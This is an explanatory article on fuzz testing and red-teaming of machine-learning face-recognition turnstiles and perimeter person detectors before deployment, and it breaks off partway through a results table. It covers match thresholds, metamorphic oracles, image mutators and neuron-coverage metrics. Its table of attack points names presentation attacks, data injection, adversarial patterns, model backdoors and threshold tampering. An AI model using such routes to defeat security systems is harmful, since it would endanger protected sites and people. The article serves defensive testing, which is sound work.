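# Fuzz testing and red-teaming of AI-enabled security systems before deployment

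## What is tested, and what do fuzzing and red-teaming mean?

Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, automatically runs a program or model on a very large number of generated or altered inputs and checks each result for failure. In red-teaming, people test a system by acting as an attacker with a stated goal, knowledge and budget. Both methods began outside machine learning, but engineers now apply them to security systems with a machine-learning component. These are either surveillance systems, which watch a place and raise alarms, or access systems, which admit or refuse people. The component is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function whose parameters come from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Such a network can fail without any visible fault. For example, a detector that misses an intruder gives the same output as it would for an empty field.

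### Two systems, from scene to decision

An office site might have one system of each kind. The turnstile at the entrance has a small camera. When an employee taps a badge and looks up, the turnstile compares the live face with the photograph the employer filed under that badge. A fixed camera along the fence covers the ground outside, and its software alerts a guard when a person appears.

In the turnstile, the sensor turns light from the face into numbers, and decoder software unpacks those numbers into a grid of pixels. Other software finds, crops and straightens the face. The neural network converts the crop into a template, a list of numbers that should be similar for two pictures of the same person and different for pictures of different people. A matcher compares the new template with the stored one and computes a similarity score. If the score reaches a set value, the match threshold,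 the controller unlocks the gate.

The perimeter camera starts the same way but under worse conditions. The subject is far away, the light is often poor, and the video is compressed to cross the site's network, then decoded. The neural network here is a detector that outputs boxes for every frame, each with a confidence score for the label "person". Boxes that score above a threshold count as detections. A few simple rules then determine whether an alarm appears on the guard's screen. For example, a box may have to persist for several frames inside a marked zone.

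An attacker can act at nearly every step of both. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), a framework from two international standards bodies, starts from the premise that attacks on a biometric system can come at any point and from anyone, insiders included. *Cybersecurity* (2022), an overview of that field, lists five points: a fake shown to the sensor, old data replayed between sensor and processing, the matcher, the stored templates and the final decision. With the camera added, and the routes that a machine-learning component opens, the list looks like this:

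| Step | Turnstile | Perimeter camera | What an attacker might do there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene and sensor | Face at the gate | Person near the fence | Show a fake face (a presentation attack); wear or place an adversarial pattern, computed to make the model err |
| Link and decoder | Short internal link | Compressed video over a network | Replace the sensor's data (an injection attack); send data that the decoder mishandles |
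| Neural network | Face to template | Frame to boxes and scores | Alter the stored model; plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off |
| Stored data and settings | Templates, match threshold | Alarm threshold, zones | Change a template or a threshold |
| Decision | Unlock signal | Alarm message | Forge or suppress it |

Several of these routes require no knowledge of machine learning. Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023), of Sandia National Laboratories, note in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* that an intruder could swap the saved model for another or change a threshold setting. Even a thorough test of the neural network alone does not cover most of the table. Published standards are also narrow in scope. The ISO/IEC framework covers only what a person presents to a sensor that is working properly. A working draft, ISO/IEC's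 *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), covers data that is replaced after it leaves the sensor. ISO/IEC's standard on the security evaluation of biometric systems (2025) omits requirements for databases and communication channels.

### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

A similarity score ranks pairs of face images from less alike to more alike, but it is not the probability that a pair shows the same person. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains how training produces this ranking. In the simplest form, developers run the network on pairs of face images and adjust its parameters so that pairs of the same person score higher and pairs of different people score lower. Somebody then has to choose the threshold that divides the ranking in two. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology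 (NIST) counts a false match whenever images of two different people score at or above the threshold.

The false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that the matcher wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that it wrongly rejects. In an example with invented numbers, a tester runs 100,000 different-person comparisons and 10,000 same-person comparisons through the turnstile's matcher.

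| Match threshold | Different-person pairs accepted | False match rate | Same-person pairs refused | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2,000 | 2% | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 200 | 0.2% | 50 | 0.5% |
| 0.70 | 20 | 0.02% | 200 | 2% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.002% | 900 | 9% |

Every row uses the same network with a different threshold. If employees pass the turnstile 2,000 times a day, a threshold of 0.60 wrongly refuses them ten times a day and admits one in 500 strangers who try a found badge. A threshold of 0.80 wrongly refuses employees 180 times a day and admits one stranger in 50,000. The right threshold depends on what the turnstile protects and how many staff are free to sort out refusals.

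A turnstile without badges has a harder task, because it must search the whole staff list, or gallery, for each face. If a stranger's comparisons with N enrolled people were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, where FMR is the false match rate. With 1,000 employees, that chance is about 18% at an FMR of 0.02% and about 2% at 0.002%. Real comparisons are not independent, so the formula is only a guide, but a threshold that suits a turnstile that checks both badge and face can be far too loose for a gallery search.

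Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, tested face recognition for aircraft boarding, in which each traveller's face is searched against a gallery of stored photographs. They simulated 567 flights of 420 travellers each and set the threshold so that about one in 3,333 searches for people not in the gallery would wrongly return a match. With one stored photograph per traveller, seven algorithms from 2020 and 2021 each let at least 99.5% of travellers board after a single look at the camera. With a gallery of 42,000 people, as at a central checkpoint, error rates were often three times as high. These accuracy figures are now five years old and are more useful for illustrating the method than for judging current products.

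Error rates in the same work are easy to misread. Grother and colleagues calculate that their setting implies one mismatch in about eight flights. That calculation assumes that no passenger is in the gallery, so wrongful boardings would be much rarer at a gate where nearly everyone holds a seat. At a single threshold, women and people of certain nationalities, often East Asian ones, tended to produce more false positives, though some algorithms did considerably better than others. A false match rate also covers only strangers who do nothing to deceive the system, so a buyer can't use it to judge how the system would handle a person who holds up a mask of an employee's face.

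The perimeter camera also has a threshold, but its errors are missed people and false alarms, and the number of frames matters more. At ten frames a second, the detector processes 864,000 frames a day. One false detection per 100,000 frames (again an invented rate) would mean eight or nine a day from a single camera. An installer who wants to spare the guards these false alarms will raise the threshold, and the detector will then miss some people at the far end of the fence.

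Attackers also want different things from the two systems. ISO/IEC distinguish an impostor, who wants the system to recognise him as somebody else, from a concealer, who wants it not to recognise him. An impostor at the turnstile benefits from a low threshold, while an intruder at the fence is more like a concealer and benefits from a high one.

### Fuzzing, from crashes to wrong answers

Barton Miller named fuzzing in 1988, in a project for his operating-systems class at the University of Wisconsin. His team fed random input to Unix command-line utilities and crashed 25 to 33 percent of the ones they tested. The method took little effort because of its oracle, the rule for deciding whether an output is wrong. A crash or a hang was a failure and anything else was a pass, so nobody had to know the correct output.

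Later fuzzers became more selective. Many make small changes to valid files, since purely random data rarely gets past a program's first checks. Coverage-guided fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches, then keep and further alter the inputs that reach something new, because a fuzzer can't find a bug in code it never runs. A fuzzer can still run the code and miss the bug, so several weeks without a crash do not prove a program correct.

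All of this applies directly to the software that decodes the turnstile's images, but the crash oracle is nearly useless for the neural network. A detector that misses a man at the fence has still executed every instruction properly and returned a valid but wrong number. The tester also doesn't have a correct label for each of a million altered pictures. Testers usually rely instead on a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the output should behave when the input changes in a known way. For example, if the frame is darkened a little, the detector should still find the man. Fuzzing a network means generating many such changes and collecting the cases that break the rule. These cases are useful only if the rule is sound. If the tester darkens the frame until no human could find the man either, the tester learns nothing about the detector when it misses him.

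### Three uses of "red-teaming"

In physical security, a red team is a group of covert testers who try to get past guards or checkpoints with a borrowed pass or a prohibited object. The guards on shift do not know about the exercise, which mostly tests human attention and procedure. In computer security, a red team simulates an intrusion under rules the owner has agreed to, then reports how far it got and whether anybody noticed.

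AI developers use "red-teaming" in a newer, looser sense, to mean that people or automated tools probe a model for outputs it should not produce, often with no network to break into and no defender to evade. A vendor that says it has "red-teamed" a camera could therefore mean two weeks of covert attempts to get past a real fence or an afternoon of feeding odd pictures to a model. A buyer cannot tell which without knowing the testers' goal, knowledge and budget.

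Smith and colleagues adapt cyber red-teaming to systems with a machine-learning component. Their procedure begins by defining the goal, the scope and a threat model (a description of the assumed attacker). The team must be independent of the developers, so that its members can report problems without risking their careers. It traces where data enter and leave the component, plans and carries out attacks, and then works out whether the whole system can still serve its purpose. It also assesses ordinary performance, because a model can fail at a new site even without an attacker. The procedure assumes that other people are carrying out a full cyber assessment at the same time.

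The Sandia procedure also assumes a good deal of access. Smith and colleagues rate the training and evaluation data as critical, meaning that a team cannot satisfactorily complete the performance or adversarial assessment without the data or, where necessary, substitutes. Buyers will often lack the original data. The Federation of American Scientists notes that commercial face-recognition systems do not generally come with details of their training sets. A buyer's own red team will probably have to work with less access than the procedure calls for.

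### Accuracy, robustness, resistance and proof

Sales material and test reports often fail to distinguish four claims that need different evidence. One is benchmark accuracy, the share of right answers on a fixed, labelled set of images. It carries over to the office site only if the site resembles the benchmark and the people there behave like the people in the images. Grother and colleagues say they could not be sure how well their images represented the actual galleries and boarding photographs. The Federation of American Scientists puts errors at about one in 1,000 in controlled settings with cooperative subjects, depending on conditions, and describes accuracy on surveillance images of uncooperative people as much lower and harder to measure. The turnstile has cooperative subjects, but a system that tried to identify people in the fence camera's footage would not.

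A detector is robust to natural variation if its output stays correct despite rain, dusk, headlights or a dirty lens. Fuzzing with realistic image changes provides evidence of this robustness, provided the tester's list of changes covers what will occur on site. But an attacker deliberately looks for a detector's weak spots, so a detector that withstands 100,000 random alterations may still fail on one computed to defeat it.

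Red-teaming tests whether a system can resist an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defences and designs around them. Relying on the result means assuming that the team had at least the skill, time and access of the attackers the owner fears, because a weak team will produce a reassuring report about almost any system.

Unlike testing, formal verification proves mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set, so the attacker's skill is irrelevant within that set. This assumes that the set contains the inputs that matter and that the mathematical model matches the installed software. Buyers are unlikely to get the kind of guarantee they may know from encryption. In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) notes that the widely used algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, and that developers adopt many defences because they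 appear to work in practice.

### What the attacker knows

The same taxonomy sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the training data and the network's architecture and settings, and in an adaptive attack also knows the defences. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, and knows little or nothing else.

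Black-box testing, in which the tester can only query the system, covers very different levels of access. At a turnstile, the tester learns only whether the gate opened on each attempt, and a guard may be watching. A tester with the same product on a bench can make thousands of attempts in private and may also see the similarity score. A useful test report therefore states how many queries were made and what each one returned.

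NIST classifies an attacker's knowledge separately from their capability. An intruder who knows every parameter of the perimeter detector but cannot access the video link can attack the detector only by changing what the camera records. A red team that edits pixels directly in a file assumes a capability that this intruder lacks.

NIST explains that testing with full knowledge of a system, which few real attackers have, measures the system against the worst case. A successful white-box attack on the turnstile's matcher shows that a weakness exists, but not how hard it would be for an attacker without that knowledge to exploit. If a black-box attack fails, that shows only that this team did not get in with that many queries. An attacker who obtains a copy of the model is not bound by the same limits.

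## How is a neural network fuzzed?

With the turnstile's matcher on a bench, a tester can use a fuzzer to search for wrong answers. The fuzzer starts with images that the network handles correctly, changes them a little at a time, and saves the changes that cause an error. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 studies of coverage-guided testing for neural networks, the earliest from 2017, and describes a workflow that closely follows that of an ordinary coverage-guided fuzzer.

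### The loop

In the pseudocode below, a seed is an image that the fuzzer starts from, and a mutant is a changed copy of it.

```
queue    = images the network handles correctly
failures = empty list

while time remains:
    seed   = choose(queue)
    mutant = mutate(seed)
    if not valid(mutant, original of seed):
        skip to next round
    output = network(mutant)
    if oracle(original of seed, output) is "wrong":
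        add mutant to failures
    else if mutant adds something new:
        add mutant to queue
```

The tester fills the queue only with images that the network classifies correctly, so that existing errors aren't counted as new ones. *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) started with 2,000 handwritten digits and removed the 23 that its network misclassified before mutating any. The fuzzer then chooses which images to mutate. *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) gives priority to images it has seldom used, so that it doesn't spend the whole run on a few early ones. It also mutates images in batches, since a network can process many at once.

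The fuzzer records any mutant that fails the oracle's check as a failure. A mutant that passes can become a new seed if it made the network do something that no earlier image did. Fuzzers usually measure this by coverage. Neuron coverage, for example, is the share of neurons that at least one test drives above a set value. Guo and colleagues state the underlying assumption that tests are more likely to find errors when they explore more of a network's behaviour. A tester who can't see inside the network can instead keep any mutant that moves the output score closer to the threshold.

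The validity check and the oracle both use the original image as their reference, because small changes add up. An image may be black after ten rounds of darkening, even if each round made only a harmless change.

### Failures without a crash

Ordinary software can often reject a meaningless input, as when a square-root function reports an error for a negative number. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, contrast this with a classifier of animal pictures, which will name an animal even when the picture shows a car. The turnstile's matcher likewise returns a score for any pair of images, so the tester has to supply the rule for deciding when a score is wrong.

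Testers usually judge the result with a metamorphic relation, which needs no label. They run the network on the source image and on the changed one, then compare the two outputs. *MarMot* (2023), a study of driving systems, notes that a network can satisfy such a relation and still be wrong. For example, a detector passes if it misses a man in both the original frame and a brightened copy. A matcher that accepts everyone passes every test in which an employee must stay accepted. Testers can avoid the first problem by starting from images the network handles correctly, and the second by testing strangers as well as employees. The relation also stops being valid once a change hides the man from human viewers.

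In differential testing, the tester runs several networks on the same image and investigates whenever they disagree, instead of relying on a rule about the change. This doesn't need labels either, but a disagreement doesn't show which network is at fault, and the majority can be wrong. Two face matchers may disagree only because their owners chose different thresholds. The more serious weakness is that the networks can all make the same mistake. If three detectors trained on similar daytime footage all miss a person in a dark coat at dusk, they agree and the test passes.

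The method works best on two systems that should give the same answer. Camera makers often shrink a trained network to fit a small chip by storing its parameters with fewer bits, a step called quantization. Xie and colleagues list video surveillance among the uses for which developers quantize networks, and note that quantization can introduce defects. A tester can run both versions on the same images and collect those in which only the quantized one misses an intruder. A vendor that tests only the full network will not find these failures, because they occur only in the version installed on the camera.

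Physical sensors add noise to any such comparison, so *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) compares outputs statistically rather than expecting them to be identical. A tester who runs the turnstile test through a real camera, instead of feeding files to the matcher, needs to do the same, because two pictures of an unchanged face will not get exactly the same score.

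### Rules for matchers and detectors

For the two example systems, the rules might look like this:

| Starting point | Change | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Same-person pair, score at or above the match threshold | Any change after which people still recognise the face | Score stays at or above the threshold |
| Different-person pair, score below the threshold | Any change that does not make the face resemble the enrolled person | Score stays below the threshold |
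| Frame with a person whom the detector finds | Any change after which people still see the person | Detector still finds a person in the right place |
| The same frame | An unrelated object added elsewhere | Detector still finds the person |
| Frame with nobody in it | Rain, dusk, headlights | Detector finds nobody |

The rule for different-person pairs permits far more changes than the rule for same-person pairs. A turnstile should refuse an employee's face if the image has been distorted beyond recognition. But an unrecognisable image should never match an employee's photograph, so a false match is usually a real failure however bad the image looks. False refusals and missed people need much more checking, because the changes may have made the person unrecognisable.

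Testing a detector also requires a definition of "in the right place." *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (2019) moves the expected box along with the picture, so if the tester flips the frame from left to right, the expected box flips too. It counts the object as found if the overlap between the expected and reported boxes exceeds a set level. The added-object rule comes from *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019), which requires that inserting a new object not change what the detector finds in the rest of the image. For a camera at a fence, adding a parked van at one end of the frame should not make the detector miss a man at the other end.

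These rules apply to single frames, but the software may raise an alarm only after a box persists for several frames. In that case, missing the man occasionally may not matter, but missing him in every fourth frame might suppress the alarm altogether. The tester should therefore apply the rules to the alarms the guard sees as well as to the network's boxes.

### One face through three mutations

Suppose the turnstile's match threshold is 0.60. Ana is an employee, and a stranger has found her badge. The fuzzer changes the live image three times, keeping the earlier changes each time, and compares the result with the photograph on file. The scores are invented.

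| Changes to the live image | Ana against her photograph | Stranger against Ana's photograph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74, admitted | 0.47, refused |
| Darker | 0.70, admitted | 0.50, refused |
| Darker and slightly blurred | 0.64, admitted | 0.55, refused |
| Darker, slightly blurred and heavily compressed | 0.57, false refusal | 0.62, false match |

The first two mutants on each side break no rule, but each brings the score closer to the threshold, so the fuzzer keeps them and mutates them again. A tester who tried one change at a time might have found neither error. Adjusting the threshold would not fix both errors, because the stranger scores higher than Ana in the last row and any threshold low enough to admit her would also admit him.

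A person should then look at the two final images. If Ana's colleagues can't recognise her in her image, the refusal was reasonable and the tester deletes it from the list. The false match stays on the list unless the changes have made the stranger look like Ana.

The size of the change in score is also worth recording. A pair that starts at 0.61 will fail after almost any mutation, mostly because of its starting score. A pair that falls from 0.95 to 0.65 still passes, but the mutation has changed the score far more than it should have.

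### Ways of changing an image

Fuzzers change images with components called mutators. The table gives the main kinds and the point at which each stops being a fair test.

| Mutator | What it imitates | When the expected answer no longer holds |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Dusk at the fence, sun behind an employee's head | Nobody could make out the face or figure |
| Blur and noise | Movement, poor focus, a sensor at night | The identifying detail is gone |
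| Weather | Rain, fog, drops on the lens | Fog hides the person |
| Compression | Video squeezed through a busy network | Blocks of colour replace the features |
| Pose and geometry | A turned head, a tilted camera | The visible part of the face is not in the stored photograph |
| Occlusion | A scarf, glasses, a post in front of the person | It covers nearly everything useful |
| Gradient-based change | An attacker who can edit the image data | The changes have become large enough to alter what people see |
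| Generative model | New hair, age or background | The edited face could be somebody else's |

The simple mutators need almost no compute. DeepHunter has eight: contrast, brightness, blur, noise, shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation. None imitates rain or a turned head, which are harder to simulate convincingly, and a failure under unrealistic artificial rain may be poor evidence of how the network handles real rain. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025), which tests software that locates people's joints, includes a greyscale mutator to expose networks that rely too heavily on colour. This would suit a fence camera that switches to black and white at night. The paper's method can also change only the background, which should have no bearing on where the person is.

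Gradient-based mutators need white-box access to compute the gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel affects the network's output. They then change the pixels that harm the output most. Riccio and Tonella consider pixel-level methods more relevant to security testing than to ordinary functional testing, because such corruption rarely occurs in the field unless the camera malfunctions. Even in security testing, using these methods assumes an attacker who can edit the video.

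*Datamorphic Testing* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) proposes choosing mutators based on the conditions in which the system will work. The tester lists the normal conditions and collects real images of them as seeds. The tester then lists the abnormal conditions, turns those that can be simulated into mutators, and photographs the rest. For an airport passport gate, abnormal conditions include heavy makeup, an old passport photograph and dust on the lens.

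The number of combinations grows quickly. Applying each of 13 mutators once to each of 200 seed images produces 2,600 images. Applying every pair of mutators adds another 15,600, even if their order makes no difference. A fuzzer can run only a limited number of tests, so it uses feedback to choose the combinations that look most promising.

### From DeepXplore to DeepHunter

DeepXplore, published in 2017, introduced neuron coverage and combined it with differential testing. It ran several networks on the same image and used their gradients to search for changes that made their outputs differ while activating more neurons. Its mutators altered the lighting, added a small patch of random pixels, or changed random squares.

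In 2018 researchers at Google released TensorFuzz, which introduced the growing queue of inputs used in coverage-guided fuzzing. It treated an image as new if the pattern of activity inside the network was far enough from every pattern already seen. One thing it looked for was numerical faults, in which a calculation produces an invalid value instead of a number. These faults are as unmistakable as crashes, but they account for few of the errors that a security buyer worries about.

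DeepHunter, from the same year, aims to keep its mutants meaningful. Xie and colleagues allow only one geometric change, such as a rotation, between a seed and any of its descendants, because several in a row are more likely to ruin the image. The fuzzer can change pixel values repeatedly, as long as it alters either a small share of the pixels by any amount or a larger share by a limited amount. After a rotation, it measures later changes against the rotated original, because the pixels no longer line up with those in the unrotated image. The team tested seven networks on three image collections, using six coverage measures as feedback.

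The pixel limit only approximates human judgement. If a few pixels can change by any amount, one digit could turn into another. Yet a person might have no trouble reading a digit after the whole picture has been brightened considerably.

### Does the mutant still show the same thing?

Riccio and Tonella tested that assumption with human judges. They had five test generators, including DeepXplore, produce images that a network misclassified, and 220 people judged the results, two to each image. Riccio and Tonella call an image valid if people can confidently give it one of the labels the network is supposed to know. The correct label for a valid image can still differ from the original one. If a picture of a 5 has been altered so much that it clearly shows a 1, a network that classifies it as a 1 has made no mistake.

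Handwritten digits held up fairly well, with about 96% of the images valid on average. Photographs of house numbers were much worse. Each of these began as a 5:

| Generator | Method | Judges saw a house number | Of those, still a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Changes pixels | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | Changes pixels | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | Generative model | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | Generative model | 81% | 46% |
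| DeepJanus | Redraws outlines | 61% | 9% |

The percentages leave out the images on which the two judges disagreed, which made up between a quarter and a third of the total. Sinvad had reported all 100 of its judged images as errors by the network. The judges agreed with each other on 74 of these. They saw a house number in 67 of the 74, but only about six still showed a 5.

Automatic checks help only partly. The two that Riccio and Tonella tried agreed with the human judges 78% of the time. Both measure whether an image resembles the training data, not whether it still shows the same thing. On a large collection of everyday photographs, both checks accepted every Sinvad image, but the human judges rejected 40% of the images on which the judges agreed with each other.

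### Generative and explanation-guided mutation

A fuzzer that changes pixels stays close to its seed images. It can move further from them by using a generative model, a network trained to produce images. The model builds each image from a short list of numbers, so a small change to the list can alter the style, angle or colour of the whole image and still leave it looking natural.

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of generative model using 364 human judges. Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in stages, did best on complex photographs. With larger changes, the diffusion model produced 73 pictures of pizza that the network misclassified. Judges recognised a real object in all 73 and still saw pizza in 63. On house numbers, the same method produced 95 apparent errors.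 Judges accepted 22 of these as house numbers and saw the original digit in only four. These counts appear to keep disputed images in the total, so they are stricter than Riccio and Tonella's percentages. Even so, the gap between 63 out of 73 and four out of 95 is too wide to assume that a newer generator has solved the problem.

*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepHunter with three other tools and found that results depended heavily on the images. Tools that did well on simple images could struggle with complex ones. The researchers could not adapt Sinvad to their largest photographs.

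XMutant, developed by Chen and colleagues, uses a heatmap to direct mutations towards the parts of an image that most influence the network's answer. For handwritten digits, it converts the image into curves with movable control points, tends to choose a point in an influential area, and shifts it towards the centre of that area. In one of the best configurations, 200 rounds produced errors from 77% of the digits, compared with 15% for DeepJanus, which picks points at random. After 1,000 rounds, the figures were 99% and 70%. Human judges recognised about 90% of XMutant's failures as digits and about 70% as the original digit, so roughly three in ten of its reported errors were doubtful.

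XMutant needs a description of the image that it can alter in a meaningful way. Curves can describe digits, but Riccio and Tonella could not find an equivalent for complex photographs. Chen and colleagues tested XMutant on digits, film reviews and simulated driving, but not on faces.

*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) varies how strongly each generated image is pulled towards the generator's average. A stronger pull makes the images more realistic but less varied. On handwritten digits, human reviewers accepted 11 of 25 test images without this pull and 20 of 25 at the best setting. On small colour photographs, the number rose only from 13 to 17. With samples of only 25, chance could explain part of these differences. The method also searches for images on the border between two classes, where people may hesitate over the right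 answer.

### Fuzzing face recognition

None of these generator studies used faces, and direct fuzzing of face matchers appears to be much rarer than work on digits and everyday objects. In the closest example, Zhu and colleagues started with photographs of 200 people and used an image-editing network to make 13 versions of each, with changes such as glasses, a fringe, a beard, paler skin or a younger face. They ran the 2,600 edited images through four matchers, from Tencent, Baidu, Face++ and the open-source project SeetaFace. The oracle required a similarity score of at least 80 out of 100 between each photograph and its edited copy.

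This is metamorphic testing of real face matchers, but its oracle is weak. One of the edits turns a woman's face into a man's, and it is far from clear that a matcher should still accept the result as the same person. The comparison is also easier than the one at the turnstile, because an edited copy keeps the pose, lighting and expression of its original, whereas Ana may look quite different from a photograph taken four years ago. Zhu and colleagues also used the matchers' own similarity scores, rather than human judges, to assess whether the edits were valid test cases. If a matcher ignores the features that an edit has changed, its high score is no evidence that a colleague would recognise the face. The matchers date from 2018, so the test design is now more useful than the scores.

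*CounterFace* (2024) applies controlled edits to artificial faces and runs them through two commercial matchers and four open-source ones. It reports false match and false non-match rates, aiming for 75 pairs of faces for each combination of edited feature and demographic group, which is far too few to measure a false match rate of 0.02%. It keeps no queue of inputs and uses no feedback to choose new ones, so it is a planned evaluation rather than fuzzing. It still shows that a tester can probe commercial matchers with systematic edits and no access to their internals.

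Artificial faces also provide a simple oracle for false matches. A generated portrait belongs to nobody, so any match with a real person is an error, unless the generator has reproduced a face from its training images. *Coincidental Generation*, a 2023 study, put 1,000 such portraits through a celebrity-recognition system, which named a real person for 144 of them.

The system counted anything above 0.50 confidence as a match and searched a whole collection of famous faces, so the figure can't be applied to a turnstile that makes one comparison at a stricter threshold. A tester could still run the same check on the turnstile's matcher, comparing thousands of generated faces with each employee's photograph without recruiting strangers.

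## What does a coverage figure show?

Fuzzers for neural networks usually report a coverage figure alongside the failures they find. In ordinary software, 90% line coverage means that the tests never ran 10% of the lines. Line coverage is useless for a neural network, which performs nearly the same arithmetic on every image and would score close to 100% after just one. Researchers have therefore counted neurons and their outputs. A tester can also ignore the inside of the network and count the lighting conditions, distances or types of attack that the tests included.

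### Counting neurons

A neuron outputs one number for each image, or several if the network applies it at many positions. For neuron coverage, the tester chooses a threshold t that a neuron's output has to exceed to count as covered. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) proposed finer measures based on the lowest and highest output each neuron gives on the training images, called low and high below.

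```
N = number of neurons
k = number of equal sections between a neuron's low and high
U = number of neurons that some test image drives above high
L = number of neurons that some test image drives below low

neuron coverage                   = (neurons driven above t) / N
k-multisection neuron coverage    = (sections reached, summed over neurons) / (k × N)
neuron boundary coverage          = (U + L) / (2 × N)
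strong neuron activation coverage = U / N
```

Ma and colleagues treat the span between low and high as a neuron's main working range and everything outside it as a corner case. Ordinary test images rarely reach the corner cases because they resemble the training images. On VGG-19, a large image classifier, 5,000 ordinary test images gave a neuron boundary coverage of 2.8%.

Surprise coverage considers many neurons together. The tester represents each image by the outputs of one network layer, then computes how unusual those outputs are compared with those of the training images. In the distance-based version, the surprise score is a / b, where a is the distance from the test image to the nearest training image of the class the network assigned to the test image, and b is the distance from that training image to the nearest one of any other class. Other versions use the negative logarithm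 of an estimated density, or a distance that allows for how widely each class spreads in each direction.

The tester then divides the scores from 0 to an upper limit into equal buckets:

```
surprise coverage = (buckets that contain at least one test image's score) / (number of buckets)
```

With ten buckets between 0 and 2, three images that score 0.30, 0.35 and 1.10 fall into two of them, so the coverage is 20%. The idea, Guo and colleagues explain, is that a good test set should range from images much like the training data to images very unlike it.

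All five measures require the outputs of neurons inside the network, so a buyer who can see only whether the turnstile opened cannot compute any of them. The distance-based surprise score also needs a predicted class, which the turnstile's matcher doesn't produce.

### Four neurons, two images

In an invented example, a network has four neurons, and each gave outputs between 0.1 and 0.9 on the training images. The tester sets t at 0.5 and divides each neuron's range into four sections 0.2 wide.

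| Neuron | Output on image A | Output on image B | Above 0.5? | Sections reached | Outside the range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Yes | 2 | No |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.28 | No | 1 | No |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.05 | No | 1 | Below, on B |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.60 | Yes | 1 | Above, on A |

Neuron coverage is 2/4, or 50%. The images reach five of the 16 sections, so k-multisection coverage is 31%. Neuron boundary coverage is (1 + 1)/8, or 25%, and strong neuron activation coverage is 1/4, also 25%.

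These figures depend heavily on the threshold t, which the tester chooses. With t at 0.25, the same two images cover all four neurons, and with t at 0.9 they cover only one. Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, measured neuron coverage on a real person-detection model. The same test images gave 64.81% at a threshold of 0.25, 56.44% at 0.5 and 2.55% at 0.75. A vendor's neuron coverage figure is therefore of very little use unless the vendor also reports the threshold.

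None of the formulas includes the network's answer. If both images show a man at the fence, and the detector finds him in A but misses him in B, coverage is the same as if it had found him in both.

### Does higher coverage mean better tests?

Ma and colleagues argued that higher coverage may indicate a better chance of finding defects. They measured coverage on 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, then again after adding 10,000 adversarial copies. On one small network, strong neuron activation coverage rose from 13.5% to 27.7% with one kind of attack. But adding images can never lower these coverage measures, and here the number of images had doubled. An algorithm had also altered the added images to cause errors, so the rise doesn't show that searching for higher coverage would find the errors a guard cares about.

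Other researchers soon tested the link, and Pavlitskaya and colleagues summarise four of their studies. Zenan Li's team (2019) found no correlation between a test set's coverage and how many of its ordinary images a network misclassified. They also argued that coverage offered no advantage over standard attack methods for producing adversarial images. Dong and colleagues (2019) studied 100 image classifiers and found that models with high coverage were not necessarily robust, and that retraining that raised coverage didn't necessarily make a model more robust. The different coverage measures correlated with one another, so a vendor's high figures on three of them are weaker evidence than they may seem.

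Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found fewer failures when their search took neuron coverage into account. Yan and colleagues (2020) found that higher coverage did not necessarily lead to a better model. All of these studies except Li's used only small pictures of digits and everyday objects. Guo and colleagues link a slight dip in publications on coverage-guided testing in 2021 to this growing scepticism, and report that publications recovered from 2022 as researchers proposed new measures.

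### A person detector with and without coverage

Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested the idea on a task much closer to the perimeter camera's. They used YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, and images of crowded indoor and outdoor scenes from the CrowdHuman dataset. They trained a baseline model on about 10,000 images, set aside 5,000 for fuzzing, and tested on another 4,370. Their main score was mean average precision (mAP), which falls when a detector misses people or reports people who aren't there. The baseline scored 43.45% on clean test images, 28.71% on adversarial versions of them, and an average of 25.32% on artificially corrupted versions.

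The fuzzer made natural changes to brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness, and also flipped, shifted, rescaled and cropped the images. It rejected images that had changed too much, using a check adapted from DeepHunter. Separate runs used an adversarial attack that makes a detector report a dense mass of false boxes. A changed image counted as a bug if:

```
mAP(changed) / mAP(original) ≤ α
```

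The researchers set α at 0.6 or 0.3, so the score had to fall by at least 40% or at least 70%. In the version with a coverage condition, the changed image also had to satisfy:

```
coverage(original) < coverage(changed)
```

They tried neuron coverage, neuron boundary coverage, strong neuron activation coverage, and the last two combined. They then retrained the detector on its original training images plus the bugs. For each kind of change, this produced eight models with a coverage condition and two without. The table shows the average gain in detection score over the baseline.

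| Source of bugs | Test images | Gain with coverage | Gain without coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural changes | Clean | 26.29% | 25.93% |
| Natural changes | Adversarial | 60.25% | 63.46% |
| Natural changes | Corrupted | 36.71% | 39.34% |
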